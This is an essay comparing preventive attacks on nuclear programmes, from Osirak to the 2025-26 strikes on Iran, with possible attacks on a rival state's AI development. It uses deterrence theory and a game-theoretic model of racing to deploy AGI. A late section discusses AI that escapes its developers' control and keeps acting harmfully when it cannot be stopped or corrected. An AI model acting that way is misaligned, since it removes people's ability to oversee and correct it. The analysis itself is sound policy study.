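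By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons-grade, which is 90%. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has said that amount could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States joined about a week later, bombing Natanz, the buried plant at Fordow and facilities at Isfahan.

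Officials disagreed about how far the bombs had set back Iran's nuclear programme. President Trump said they had "obliterated" the enrichment sites and set the programme back by decades, while an Israeli military spokesman quoted by RTÉ claimed a delay of several years. *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt* (Croucher, 2026) reports that a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment estimated a setback of a few months, and that the Pentagon later settled on one to two years. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The U.S.-Israeli Joint War on Iran*, the CIA's director cited new intelligence of far more severe damage.

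Much of the disagreement concerned the uranium, which Iran kept in canisters about the size of a scuba tank. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026), Iran told the IAEA before the war that it would move nuclear material if attacked, and on 16 June it reported that it had done so. The storage tunnels at Isfahan were too deep for the largest American conventional bomb to reach, so the United States bombed the entrances. The IAEA estimated in March 2026 that a little over 200 kilograms of the uranium lay under Isfahan, enough for about five warheads after further enrichment, but it was less sure about the rest.

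A much larger attack followed on Saturday 28 February 2026, after three rounds of talks that month. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran’s Nuclear Program* reports Oman's claim that the two sides had agreed to send technical teams to the IAEA the following Monday. Trump named four military aims: stopping an Iranian bomb, destroying Iran's missiles, weakening its allied militias and eliminating its navy. He also called on Iranians to overthrow their government. The attackers called the operation "pre-emptive", according to Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026), but as counter-proliferation it was preventive. An expert in the Royal United Services Institute's *US and Israel said Iran’s nuclear weapons research was a reason* (2026) observed that by all accounts Iran had not taken the political decision to build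 a weapon.

The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons in the 1990s. His son Mojtaba succeeded him. Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the son wants a warhead small enough for a long-range missile. The war brought him to power but may not have changed his views, since officials cautioned that much of the evidence about them predates it. Daily Dispatch's *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (2026) points out that in May 2026, nearly three months after the second attack began, US intelligence still estimated that Iran would need less than a year to produce a weapon, as it had after the June 2025 strikes.

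Outsiders know less about Iran's nuclear programme than they did before the bombing. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day and they have never seen the plant. In November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has let inspectors into undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power reactor but into none of the bombed ones. The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 in September to report Iran to the UN Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any action, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran replied that it could not discuss inspections while the American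 president was threatening to bomb its facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

US and Israeli officials believe that Iran has since moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz. Independent analysts estimate that its halls are at least 100 metres underground, while the heaviest American bunker-busting bomb reportedly penetrates about 60. After six years of satellite monitoring, CSIS could not confirm or rule out that centrifuges were inside. Trump has said that destroying the site would take an hour. Croucher argues that even a flawless strike would leave doubt about what had survived, and each round of doubt gives a reason to strike again.

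The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June 2026 in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. Each has since accused the other of breaking it. In early December, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described stalled talks, an American naval blockade and continuing exchanges of fire. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, complained that the United States had betrayed every negotiation midway, by either starting a war or violating agreements. In effect, he was describing a commitment problem on the American side, since the stronger state cannot credibly promise to stop attacking.

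### What the attacked programmes had in common

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) assembled a dataset of every instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a country struck, or seriously considered striking, another's nuclear facilities, and tested what distinguished those pairs of countries from the rest. A state was more likely to attack, or seriously consider it, when the two had a history of violent conflict, when the target was highly autocratic and when their foreign policies diverged. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the original code on the same data and obtained the same estimate for violent conflict, which is significant at the 1% level. This confirms the calculation, but because the data were the same, it doesn't test whether the cases were well chosen.

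In Fuhrmann's survey, which predates the 2025 strikes on Iran, only four states without nuclear weapons had their nuclear programmes attacked: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Iraq's programme was attacked by Iran in 1980, by Israel in 1981, and by the United States in 1991, 1993 and 1998, the last time with Britain. All four targets were dictatorships or close to it. States seriously considered attacking at least six other programmes but did not: those of China, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa.

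In an earlier version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) draw a bolder conclusion. They challenge the view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters states from attacking, and find that states will accept serious consequences when the threat looks grave enough. Fuhrmann's own case histories don't fit this conclusion well. The United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because the military consequences looked too severe, and India dropped a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly because it expected international condemnation.

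Some of the difference may come from how the data treat abandoned plans. A government that plans an attack but abandons it for fear of war counts as having seriously considered one. Grouping such cases with actual strikes makes it hard to detect how the expected consequences affect the final decision. A reasonable reading is that enmity decides which programmes a government considers attacking, while the expected consequences have more influence on which plans it carries out.

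### How good the estimates were

Leaders act on estimates of a programme's progress, and those estimates have erred in both directions.

| Programme | What US officials expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Agencies: 1953; Groves: 20 years; Truman: never | First test in August 1949 |
| China | August 1964: probably no test before the end of the year | First test in October 1964 |
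| Iraq | October 2002: a weapon between 2007 and 2009, or within a year with foreign material | No programme since 1991 |

These famous cases may make the record look worse than it was. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount published a more systematic study in 2014. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper with the same subtitle as their article, calls the American record uneven because the United States overestimated some programmes' progress and underestimated others'. An attacker could correct for a consistent bias, but with errors in both directions it would be unsure which way to adjust. Assessments did become somewhat more accurate over time, and the online appendix for *Learning to Predict Proliferation* tests several explanations for why.

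The organisation of intelligence work mattered as well as secrecy. In *The Nuclear Spies*, Houghton asks why US intelligence did well against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and badly against the Soviet one. Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, summarises his answer as centralisation, since Groves controlled the whole wartime effort against Germany and nobody had similar control of the later work on the Soviet Union. If Houghton is right, some progress looks hidden because the observer's intelligence work is poorly organised, and a rival could fix that without any change in the programme it is watching.

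### Did secrecy invite attack or prevent it?

Whether a state attacked or held back depended on what it did not know. Israel knew exactly where the reactors at Osirak and al Kibar were, but it was unsure what their owners intended and how soon they might have a bomb. American specialists had studied Fordow for more than 15 years before the United States bombed it. In these cases, uncertainty about purpose and timing added to the pressure to attack, and good information about the site made a raid possible.

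Programmes with hidden sites fared better. The Soviet plants of the 1940s were safe from any limited raid because Washington could not have drawn up a list of targets. Unknown Iraqi facilities survived the 1991 bombing, and whatever Iran has installed at its undeclared or uninspected sites may have survived two campaigns. But hiding facilities does not necessarily protect the government. An attacker that cannot find them can try to remove the regime instead, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. RUSI's *US and Israeli Strikes on Iran*, written on the day of the February 2026 attack, identified counter-proliferation through regime change as a key objective there too.

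Secrecy therefore makes small raids harder and may make large wars more attractive to a government strong enough to fight one. Attacks also produce secrecy. Iraq turned from a safeguarded reactor to a covert programme after 1981, and Iran shut inspectors out of its damaged sites after June 2025. In both cases the attacker had worse information for its next decision than for its previous one. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggests that Iran's case for building a weapon may be growing as the war goes on. If so, each strike gives the target more reason to arm and makes it harder for observers to detect that it is doing so.

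### Why great powers left each other's programmes alone

No great power has bombed another's nuclear programme in peacetime. The cases in which one great power held back from attacking another are the closest parallel to a contest over AI between the United States and China. Fear of nuclear retaliation explains less of this restraint than one might expect. The Soviet Union had no bomb before 1949 and China had none before October 1964, so until then neither could have answered an attack with nuclear weapons of its own.

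In the 1940s the United States lacked targets and had few bombs, and its European allies lay within reach of the Soviet army. It also expected its nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did, so it saw much less urgency. By 1964 it had an overwhelming arsenal and photographs of the main Chinese sites. Officials decided against an attack because they judged that they could live with a Chinese bomb and that attacking would do too much political damage, especially without Soviet agreement. The United States held back both times, but for largely different reasons, so the two cases do not establish a general rule that great powers will hold back. The arguments for and against attacking might have been more evenly balanced if the 1948 estimate had been more accurate, or if the 1964 study had treated a Chinese bomb as a greater threat.

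Attacking a rival that already has nuclear weapons is more dangerous, but governments have still considered it. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities during a border crisis in 1969, five years after the first Chinese test. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react, and the signals from Washington were discouraging. China took the danger seriously enough to disperse its leaders from Beijing, and it agreed to border talks that October. The threat had brought China to negotiations, so Moscow did not have to risk a strike that might have left some Chinese weapons intact.

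## Would a rival's control of powerful AI be intolerable?

In 1964 the State Department concluded that the United States could live with a Chinese bomb, which weakened the case for attacking China. The case for striking at a rival's AI depends on the opposite conclusion, that no state could live with a rival that had superintelligence. The harm a rival government could do to other states with an AI under its control depends mainly on whether they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. An AI that escaped its developers' control would do a different kind of harm.

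### Two levels of dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two advantages AI might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries even while their nuclear deterrents still worked. It might come from a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure, or from new kinds of drones. A "strategic monopoly" would cancel nuclear deterrence as well, perhaps through sensors that expose submarines, AI that pinpoints mobile missile launchers, or a missile defence that stops any retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect "unknown unknowns", because they see superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation. They suggest that its sole possessor might overwhelm rivals as the Conquistadors did the Aztecs.

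A strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's strong sense of the term, "complete world domination" (2014). In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that getting to AGI first would be enough to secure one. If AI advanced through numbered levels, they suggest, a state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one just behind it. A rival could also shorten a long lead by stealing model weights, and they thought AI companies could not yet prevent a well-resourced state from doing so. They accept, however, that AI systems that design better successors might open a wide lead quickly.

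Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that the fate of nuclear deterrence matters more than who wins the AI race, because the winner will not "rule the world" if deterrence survives, and everyone will be in danger if it fails. They consider a claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligent AI could find an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib think this is possible but far from obvious. Nuclear weapons are old and fairly simple technology, nobody can hack them directly because they are not networked, and many are in submarines hundreds of feet below the surface.

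### What it would take to disarm a nuclear power

James Fearon, who modelled the commitment problem in 1995, makes the main case that AI is unlikely to give one state a strategic monopoly. His argument appears in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that AI could free a state from the fear of nuclear retaliation only by making possible a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence, and he expects neither. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, reach a similar conclusion in an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. They also consider a third way a state might escape retaliation, by attacking its rival's command systems.

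Submarines are the hardest target. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies rely mostly on sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. Winter-Levy describes how AI might help by combining faint signals from sonar, from detectors that sense a steel hull's effect on the magnetic field, and from satellite radar that picks up wakes. A defender could respond by jamming the sensors or playing submarine recordings through underwater loudspeakers. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow straits, but it was never good enough to make a disarming strike possible.

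Faster research could bring such a period back. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), asks readers to imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. When the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, science would already be fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's service life. The paper offers this as a thought experiment and does not predict when such an acceleration might happen. The example shows that past difficulty in finding submarines is weak evidence of how hard they would be to find during a period of much faster research.

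AI has a better chance of finding missile launchers on land. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on trucks, which hide in tunnels or under bridges and move at night or under cloud. Satellites and aircraft already collect more data than human analysts can study, so AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search and bombard. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that drones could keep launchers under constant watch while algorithms combined the data almost in real time. Lalwani mentions crude countermeasures, such as nets over roads and dummy launchers, which multiply the targets and make every detection less certain. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down satellites.

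A missile defence would have to track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them in under half an hour. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Attackers can add decoys, which are often much cheaper than interceptors. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon points out that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's cities much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

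The attacker might instead try to block the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to do this, but the hardest to assess. The American command network has more than 150 systems, and some countries' bunkers are about 700 metres underground. Breaking into such a network might only delay retaliation, but a delay could give the attacker time to hunt down launchers and submarines. Some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, to retaliate if its leadership was killed.

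Fearon objects to the way people in this debate answer each countermeasure by crediting AI with another power. If AI can do anything that physics allows, he argues, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere, and nobody should race to build it, because no government could be trusted with it. He proposes some limits, arguing that an AI cannot predict a general who chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, or forecast events that depend on vast amounts of information it lacks. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, though he suspects that nuclear weapons would then be among the lesser problems. Such arguments cannot rule out the "unknown unknowns" that worry Hendrycks and colleagues, but governments also have no way to measure them.

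### Why destroying 99% of the warheads is not enough

Suppose a state has 200 warheads and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average two survive. The chance that none does is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, which is about 13%. The same calculation for other success rates gives:

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
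|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

Missile defence can reduce the accuracy a first strike needs. If the strike destroys 99% of the warheads and a shield stops 90% of the rest, together they stop 99.9%, which corresponds to the 99.9% row of the table. The attacker would still have an 18% chance of suffering at least one nuclear explosion.

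*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when such a gamble pays. If π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, D the damage from retaliation and I a cost that the attacker pays either way, then the prize V has to satisfy

V > [I + (1 − π)D] / π.

With π at 13% and I left out, victory would have to be worth more than six times the damage from retaliation. The paper contrasts this with a race for AGI, in which it assumes that the winner dominates the loser completely and faces no second strike. Fearon disputes that assumption for cases where the loser has nuclear weapons.

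The 13% figure assumes that each warhead's survival is independent of the others', which is doubtful because real warheads share submarines, bases and commanders. Winter-Levy says one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If the whole arsenal were on a single submarine that the attacker had a 99% chance of sinking, the chance that no warhead survived would be 99%, but in the other 1% of cases all 200 would survive, so the average number of survivors would still be two. Shared causes therefore make complete success more likely and failure much worse. A sensor that can find one submarine can probably find others of the same class, and a decoy that fools the sensor once may fool it everywhere.

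Other connections make complete success less likely. Drones following one submarine cannot follow another, and the first explosion warns every surviving crew. In the extreme case, exactly two warheads would survive every time, so the average would be unchanged but the chance of complete success would be zero. The attacker may also have underestimated the rival's defences, in which case 99% is too high across the whole arsenal.

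An attacker cannot settle such doubts by rehearsing the simultaneous destruction of every submarine, truck and silo, although its navy can practise finding its own submarines and check how often it loses track of a rival's. Fearon argues that even AGI could not reliably estimate the odds for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no realistic test. Computer sabotage is also hard to test. A trial run against a rival's real command network might look like the start of a nuclear attack, and Winter-Levy notes that a simulation is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a highly secret system.

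American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which holds that being able to destroy most of a rival's weapons is worthwhile because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) rejects this view and argues that superiority delivers much less than promised. 80,000 Hours' summary, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), likewise concludes that a 95% effective strike would leave the stakes unchanged. That seems right for a leader deciding whether to launch a surprise attack, but the weaker state would still be worse off. If its rival expected to lose two cities instead of twenty, the rival's threats would be easier to believe, and the weaker state might have to give way in a crisis even without a strike.

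### Could AI make countermeasures unaffordable?

The case for nuclear stability assumes that hiding weapons will stay cheaper than finding them. Pimpale (2026) disputes this assumption in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the leading country's cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold, while its rivals' costs stayed the same.

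The leader could then afford several huge projects at once. Radar satellites would search for the wakes of moving submarines, and satellites with lasers would search for stationary ones to a depth of about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would follow any submarines the satellites found. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would target any missile that survived the first strike. Pimpale also expects very accurate, low-yield warheads to reduce the death toll from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral taboo against a nuclear attack.

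The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker has the advantage. If AI lowers the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the defender has the advantage, but that requires a hundredfold cut. The article forecasts a tenfold cut, which would only bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile, and a few cheap decoys would then put the attacker ahead again.

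Even the tenfold cut would be hard to achieve. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration another 21% to 22%. If AI made both free, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of today's level. To reach a tenth, the cost of building and launching would also have to fall by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale argues that much of that cost also pays for mental work. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can sell for over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

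So Pimpale shows that the balance could shift far towards the attacker, but not that it would reverse. Much depends on how far behind the defender is. Its costs stay the same only if it has no comparable AI, and nets and dummy trucks need no AI. Large projects also take years and are hard to hide, but Winter-Levy points out that a state could get better at analysing data it already collects without rivals noticing in time to respond.

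If a lagging state concluded that it was about to lose its deterrent, it could build more weapons, seek a treaty or try to undo the leading state's advantage in AI. Pimpale thinks that the leader would have little reason to sign a treaty, and that sabotage would work only if it came early. This reasoning is the clearest way that fear of a strategic monopoly could lead to a preventive attack.

### Inferiority with a working deterrent

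A state can lose a great deal and still keep its nuclear weapons. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. By Winter-Levy's estimate, the United States and South Korea together have a thousand times North Korea's wealth, yet they have little power to make it give up anything it values highly. A rival enriched by AI might therefore find it equally hard to dictate terms to a nuclear power on the issues that power cares about most.

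Nuclear deterrence protects a state's lesser interests much less well than its vital ones. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Ukraine did not matter enough to Americans to risk nuclear war. If China won the race to AGI, they expect the United States would still be able to defend its own territory but not to "police the globe", for example in the South China Sea. Fearon agrees that better targeting could help a state seize territory that is not vital to its rival, and mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that AI will generally favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground.

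Nuclear weapons may not even deter attacks on nuclear forces. Russia had warned that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response, but Ukraine still used smuggled drones to destroy Russian strategic bombers on their airfields. Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* stresses how remarkable this was. Fearon cites the same operation as evidence that a determined state could smuggle in nuclear devices. The attack suggests that an AI-equipped rival might wear down a nuclear arsenal through a series of attacks, each seemingly too small to justify nuclear war. It also suggests that even a powerful state struggles to keep small weapons out.

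Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks that an AI-equipped army would have real but limited advantages. Opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist sometimes loses, and heavy firepower would keep destroying the leader's best machines. Victory in battle might not bring political control either. The United States had ample military strength in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. These examples are stronger evidence against permanent world domination than against defeat in a particular region, since the United States did overthrow both governments.

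In Fearon's 1995 model, the prospect of a worse peace, such as one with a lasting loss of influence, can be reason enough for war. But in Powell's version, no shift in power justifies fighting once war would destroy half of what is at stake, and a war between nuclear powers could easily destroy that much. Economic and conventional military inferiority is therefore a poor reason for one nuclear power to bomb another's data centres. It could be a sufficient reason for quiet computer sabotage, if that carried little risk of escalation.

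States without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally have the most to fear. A rival with subnuclear dominance could threaten their survival, and the deterrence Fearon describes would not protect them. These states are also the least able to attack a superpower's AI programme. States with small or exposed arsenals come next, since an attacker has fewer weapons to find.

### The harm from a mere risk of disarmament

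A state that doubts its weapons would survive a strike can guard against attack in ways that make everyone less safe. Winter-Levy's examples are driving mobile launchers faster, which causes accidents, and letting lower-ranking officers decide to launch. Goldstein and Salib expect more states to consider systems that retaliate automatically. A weak state could even threaten to explode a stockpile of bombs on its own remote territory, which no missile defence could stop, in the hope that the prospect of a nuclear winter would deter everyone.

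Horowitz argues that the surer states are of their second-strike capability, the less likely they are to use AI in their nuclear forces in ways that could escalate a crisis at machine speed. Tracking a rival's submarines could reduce the rival's confidence and add to the pressure to strike first, even though it may look like a tactical gain. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an adversary had already broken into its systems.

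This harm is more probable than a strategic monopoly because it requires only doubt, but it is a weaker reason to attack an AI programme. Fearon sees little remedy for first-strike fears except making retaliatory forces more robust, which he thinks is possible. Attacking the rival's AI would start the kind of crisis in which those fears are most dangerous. The argument for attack is stronger if the defender cannot strengthen its forces fast enough, which depends on how suddenly the rival's new capabilities arrive.

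### How this differs from a rival's first bomb

After August 1945 every government knew what an atomic bomb did to a city, though it could still be wrong about when a rival would get one or what the rival would do with it. The State Department's 1964 study could therefore address a fairly definite question, namely what China could achieve with a few bombs.

Nobody can yet write an equally confident study of superintelligence. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in American national security, and none was confident of predicting how AI would affect it. Winter-Levy argues that this uncertainty favours restraint, because leaders can picture a nuclear war vividly but cannot tell whether life under a rival that has won the AI race would be all that bad. But uncertainty could also weaken the case for restraint, because a government can't rule out a harm it can't describe, and a small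 chance of permanent subjection may worry it more than a familiar danger.

The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, began to make the United States vulnerable, but the United States could still retaliate, and each side could eventually deter the other. If AI gave a rival a strategic monopoly, the other side would lose its power to retaliate and could no longer rely on deterrence. If such a monopoly were likely, it would be much harder to tolerate than a rival's first bomb. On present evidence, it is unlikely between states with large, well-hidden arsenals. A rival's AI would more probably leave those states poorer, less influential and less sure of their own weapons.

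## Harm from AI that nobody controls

A rival's AI could do intolerable harm even if the rival wished nobody ill. Developers lose control of an AI system when it acts harmfully and they cannot stop or correct it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that lost control of its AI while rushing for superiority would endanger every other state. They therefore expect that state's rivals to consider sabotage whether those rivals think it will succeed or fail.

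### How an accident changes the case for attack

In the commitment problem, other states distrust what a rising state will choose to do once it is strong. Loss of control over AI would instead come from the builder's failure, so even a promise of restraint that everyone believed would not remove the danger. Other governments would need evidence about the engineering, such as how the builder tests its systems and whether it can reliably shut them down.

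Allies of a country developing transformative AI have less reason than its enemies to fear domination, but an accident could hurt them just as much. They are unlikely to bomb its data centres, though they might object to the project or withhold equipment it needs.

A government can gain from defeating its rival, but no government gains from an AI that nobody controls, and the builder loses too. A rival that found evidence of a dangerous fault might therefore do better to share it with the builder than to attack. The builder could still dismiss the warning as a trick to slow it down, or believe it and carry on for fear that someone else would finish first.

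Attack is also less likely to remove this danger than the danger of domination by one rival, because a state has to stop every project that might cause loss of control, including its own, and not just the rival's. In the earlier sum, H may be larger, since the worst outcome is human extinction, but q is smaller unless the attack leads to a general halt. A strike that left the attacker's own project running could even add to the risk if the victim rebuilt in a hurry.

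### Nuclear accidents and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

Nuclear programmes have harmed people by accident. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that its designers expected to yield four to six megatons. It yielded about fourteen and irradiated several hundred people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*. But the explosion ended once the bomb had spent its fuel. A false warning of incoming missiles could do far more damage, but only if people launched missiles in response. An AI that had escaped control, by contrast, could keep acting by itself. None of the states that attacked nuclear programmes in the cases above did so to prevent an accident.

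The closest nuclear parallel is a disaster that never happened, the ignition of the atmosphere by an atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked colleagues at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy for the reaction to spread. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described the episode in a 1991 interview that appears in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the worry, while Bethe did the calculation and found the reaction extremely unlikely.

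Emil Konopinski and two colleagues later did the calculation more thoroughly. In their 1946 report, they found that heated air would always lose more energy as radiation than it gained from the reactions, so the reactions could not sustain themselves. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2002) notes that they admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. They recommended further work but did not estimate the risk.

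In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in *The American Weekly* that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, about nine times smaller, but the quoted text and Kent's account both support three in one million.

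Bethe rejected the number. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived it in 1975, Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He believed Compton had never seen the calculations, and he told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Kent agrees that no meaningful calculation could have produced it, but infers that Compton probably did say it, because he never corrected Buck's article. The figure is therefore better evidence of the risk Compton thought acceptable than of the actual risk. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected loss of some 7,000 lives, leaving aside future generations. Kent argues that a limit consistent with official policy on radiation hazards would be nearer to one in a quadrillion per year.

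Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. That risk is a reason to stop only if stopping would prevent the disaster. If German physicists had been about to set off the same explosion, American restraint would have saved nobody. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* describes how worry about a German bomb led Compton and Oppenheimer to continue while they tried to quantify the risk. By then Germany had mostly given up on a bomb, but the Americans did not know it.

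Physicists could settle the question by calculation before the first test because they understood the reactions involved, but AI developers have no comparable calculation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers have a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, before continuing a major training run. The paper acknowledges that these arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

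### A race that a larger disaster does not slow

A rival that expects to suffer from the builder's accident might be expected to slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that it may speed up instead. In this model, pre-empting a rival means deploying AGI first, not attacking. The paper compares this race with a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike becomes worthwhile when the prize reaches

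V = [I + (1 − π)D] / π.

As before, π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation and I the attacker's fixed cost. If I = 1 and π = 0.5, victory has to be worth 102 to justify a strike when D is 100, and 1,002 when D is 1,000. Worse retaliation makes attack less attractive because a state that does not strike keeps the peace and avoids D.

In the race, π becomes the chance that the AGI does what its developers intend, D becomes the damage to each state if it does not, and I becomes the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the two states can expect

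- first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- second: −(1 − π)D.

The expected harm from disaster is the same whether a state deploys first or second, so it doesn't affect which is better. Whatever the value of D, deploying first is better when V exceeds I/π, which is 2 in this example. If the prize V is 50 and D is 100, the first state can expect −26 and the second −50. If D is 1,000, they can expect −476 and −500. Both states expect a loss in each case, but going first is better by 24. The paper calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". It runs from 2 to 102 when D is 100, and from 2 to 1,002 when D is 1,000.

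The result depends above all on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. Let r be the chance that it does so if the first state waits, and suppose that nothing happens if neither deploys. The threshold then becomes [I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D] / π, which gives these values:

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Prize needed if D = 100 | Prize needed if D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 102 | 1,002 |
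| 50% | 52 | 502 |
| 90% | 12 | 102 |
| 99% | 3 | 12 |
| 100% | 2 | 2 |

A larger disaster leaves the threshold unchanged only in the last row. Even a 10% chance that the rival would hold back restores much of the deterrent effect. Expectations can also be self-fulfilling. With a prize of 50 and D at 100, a state gets −26 by deploying first, −50 by coming second and 0 if neither deploys, so each would rush to deploy unless it were sure the other would hold back. The paper contrasts its result with a RAND model by Lisa Abraham and colleagues, in which cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. That model covers the period before the race begins, when a state's restraint can still influence its rival.

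The model also assumes that both states are equally careful. If a state thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, a larger disaster gives it more reason to go first. With D at 100, it would deploy even if the prize were worthless. If it instead puts the rival's chance at 60%, the threshold rises to 22, and to 202 when D is 1,000. Developers tend to trust their own precautions, so each side may rush to deploy first because it thinks its own AGI is safer. If the loser received a quarter of the prize, the threshold would double to 4 but would still not depend on D. If the two shared the prize equally, neither would gain by going first.

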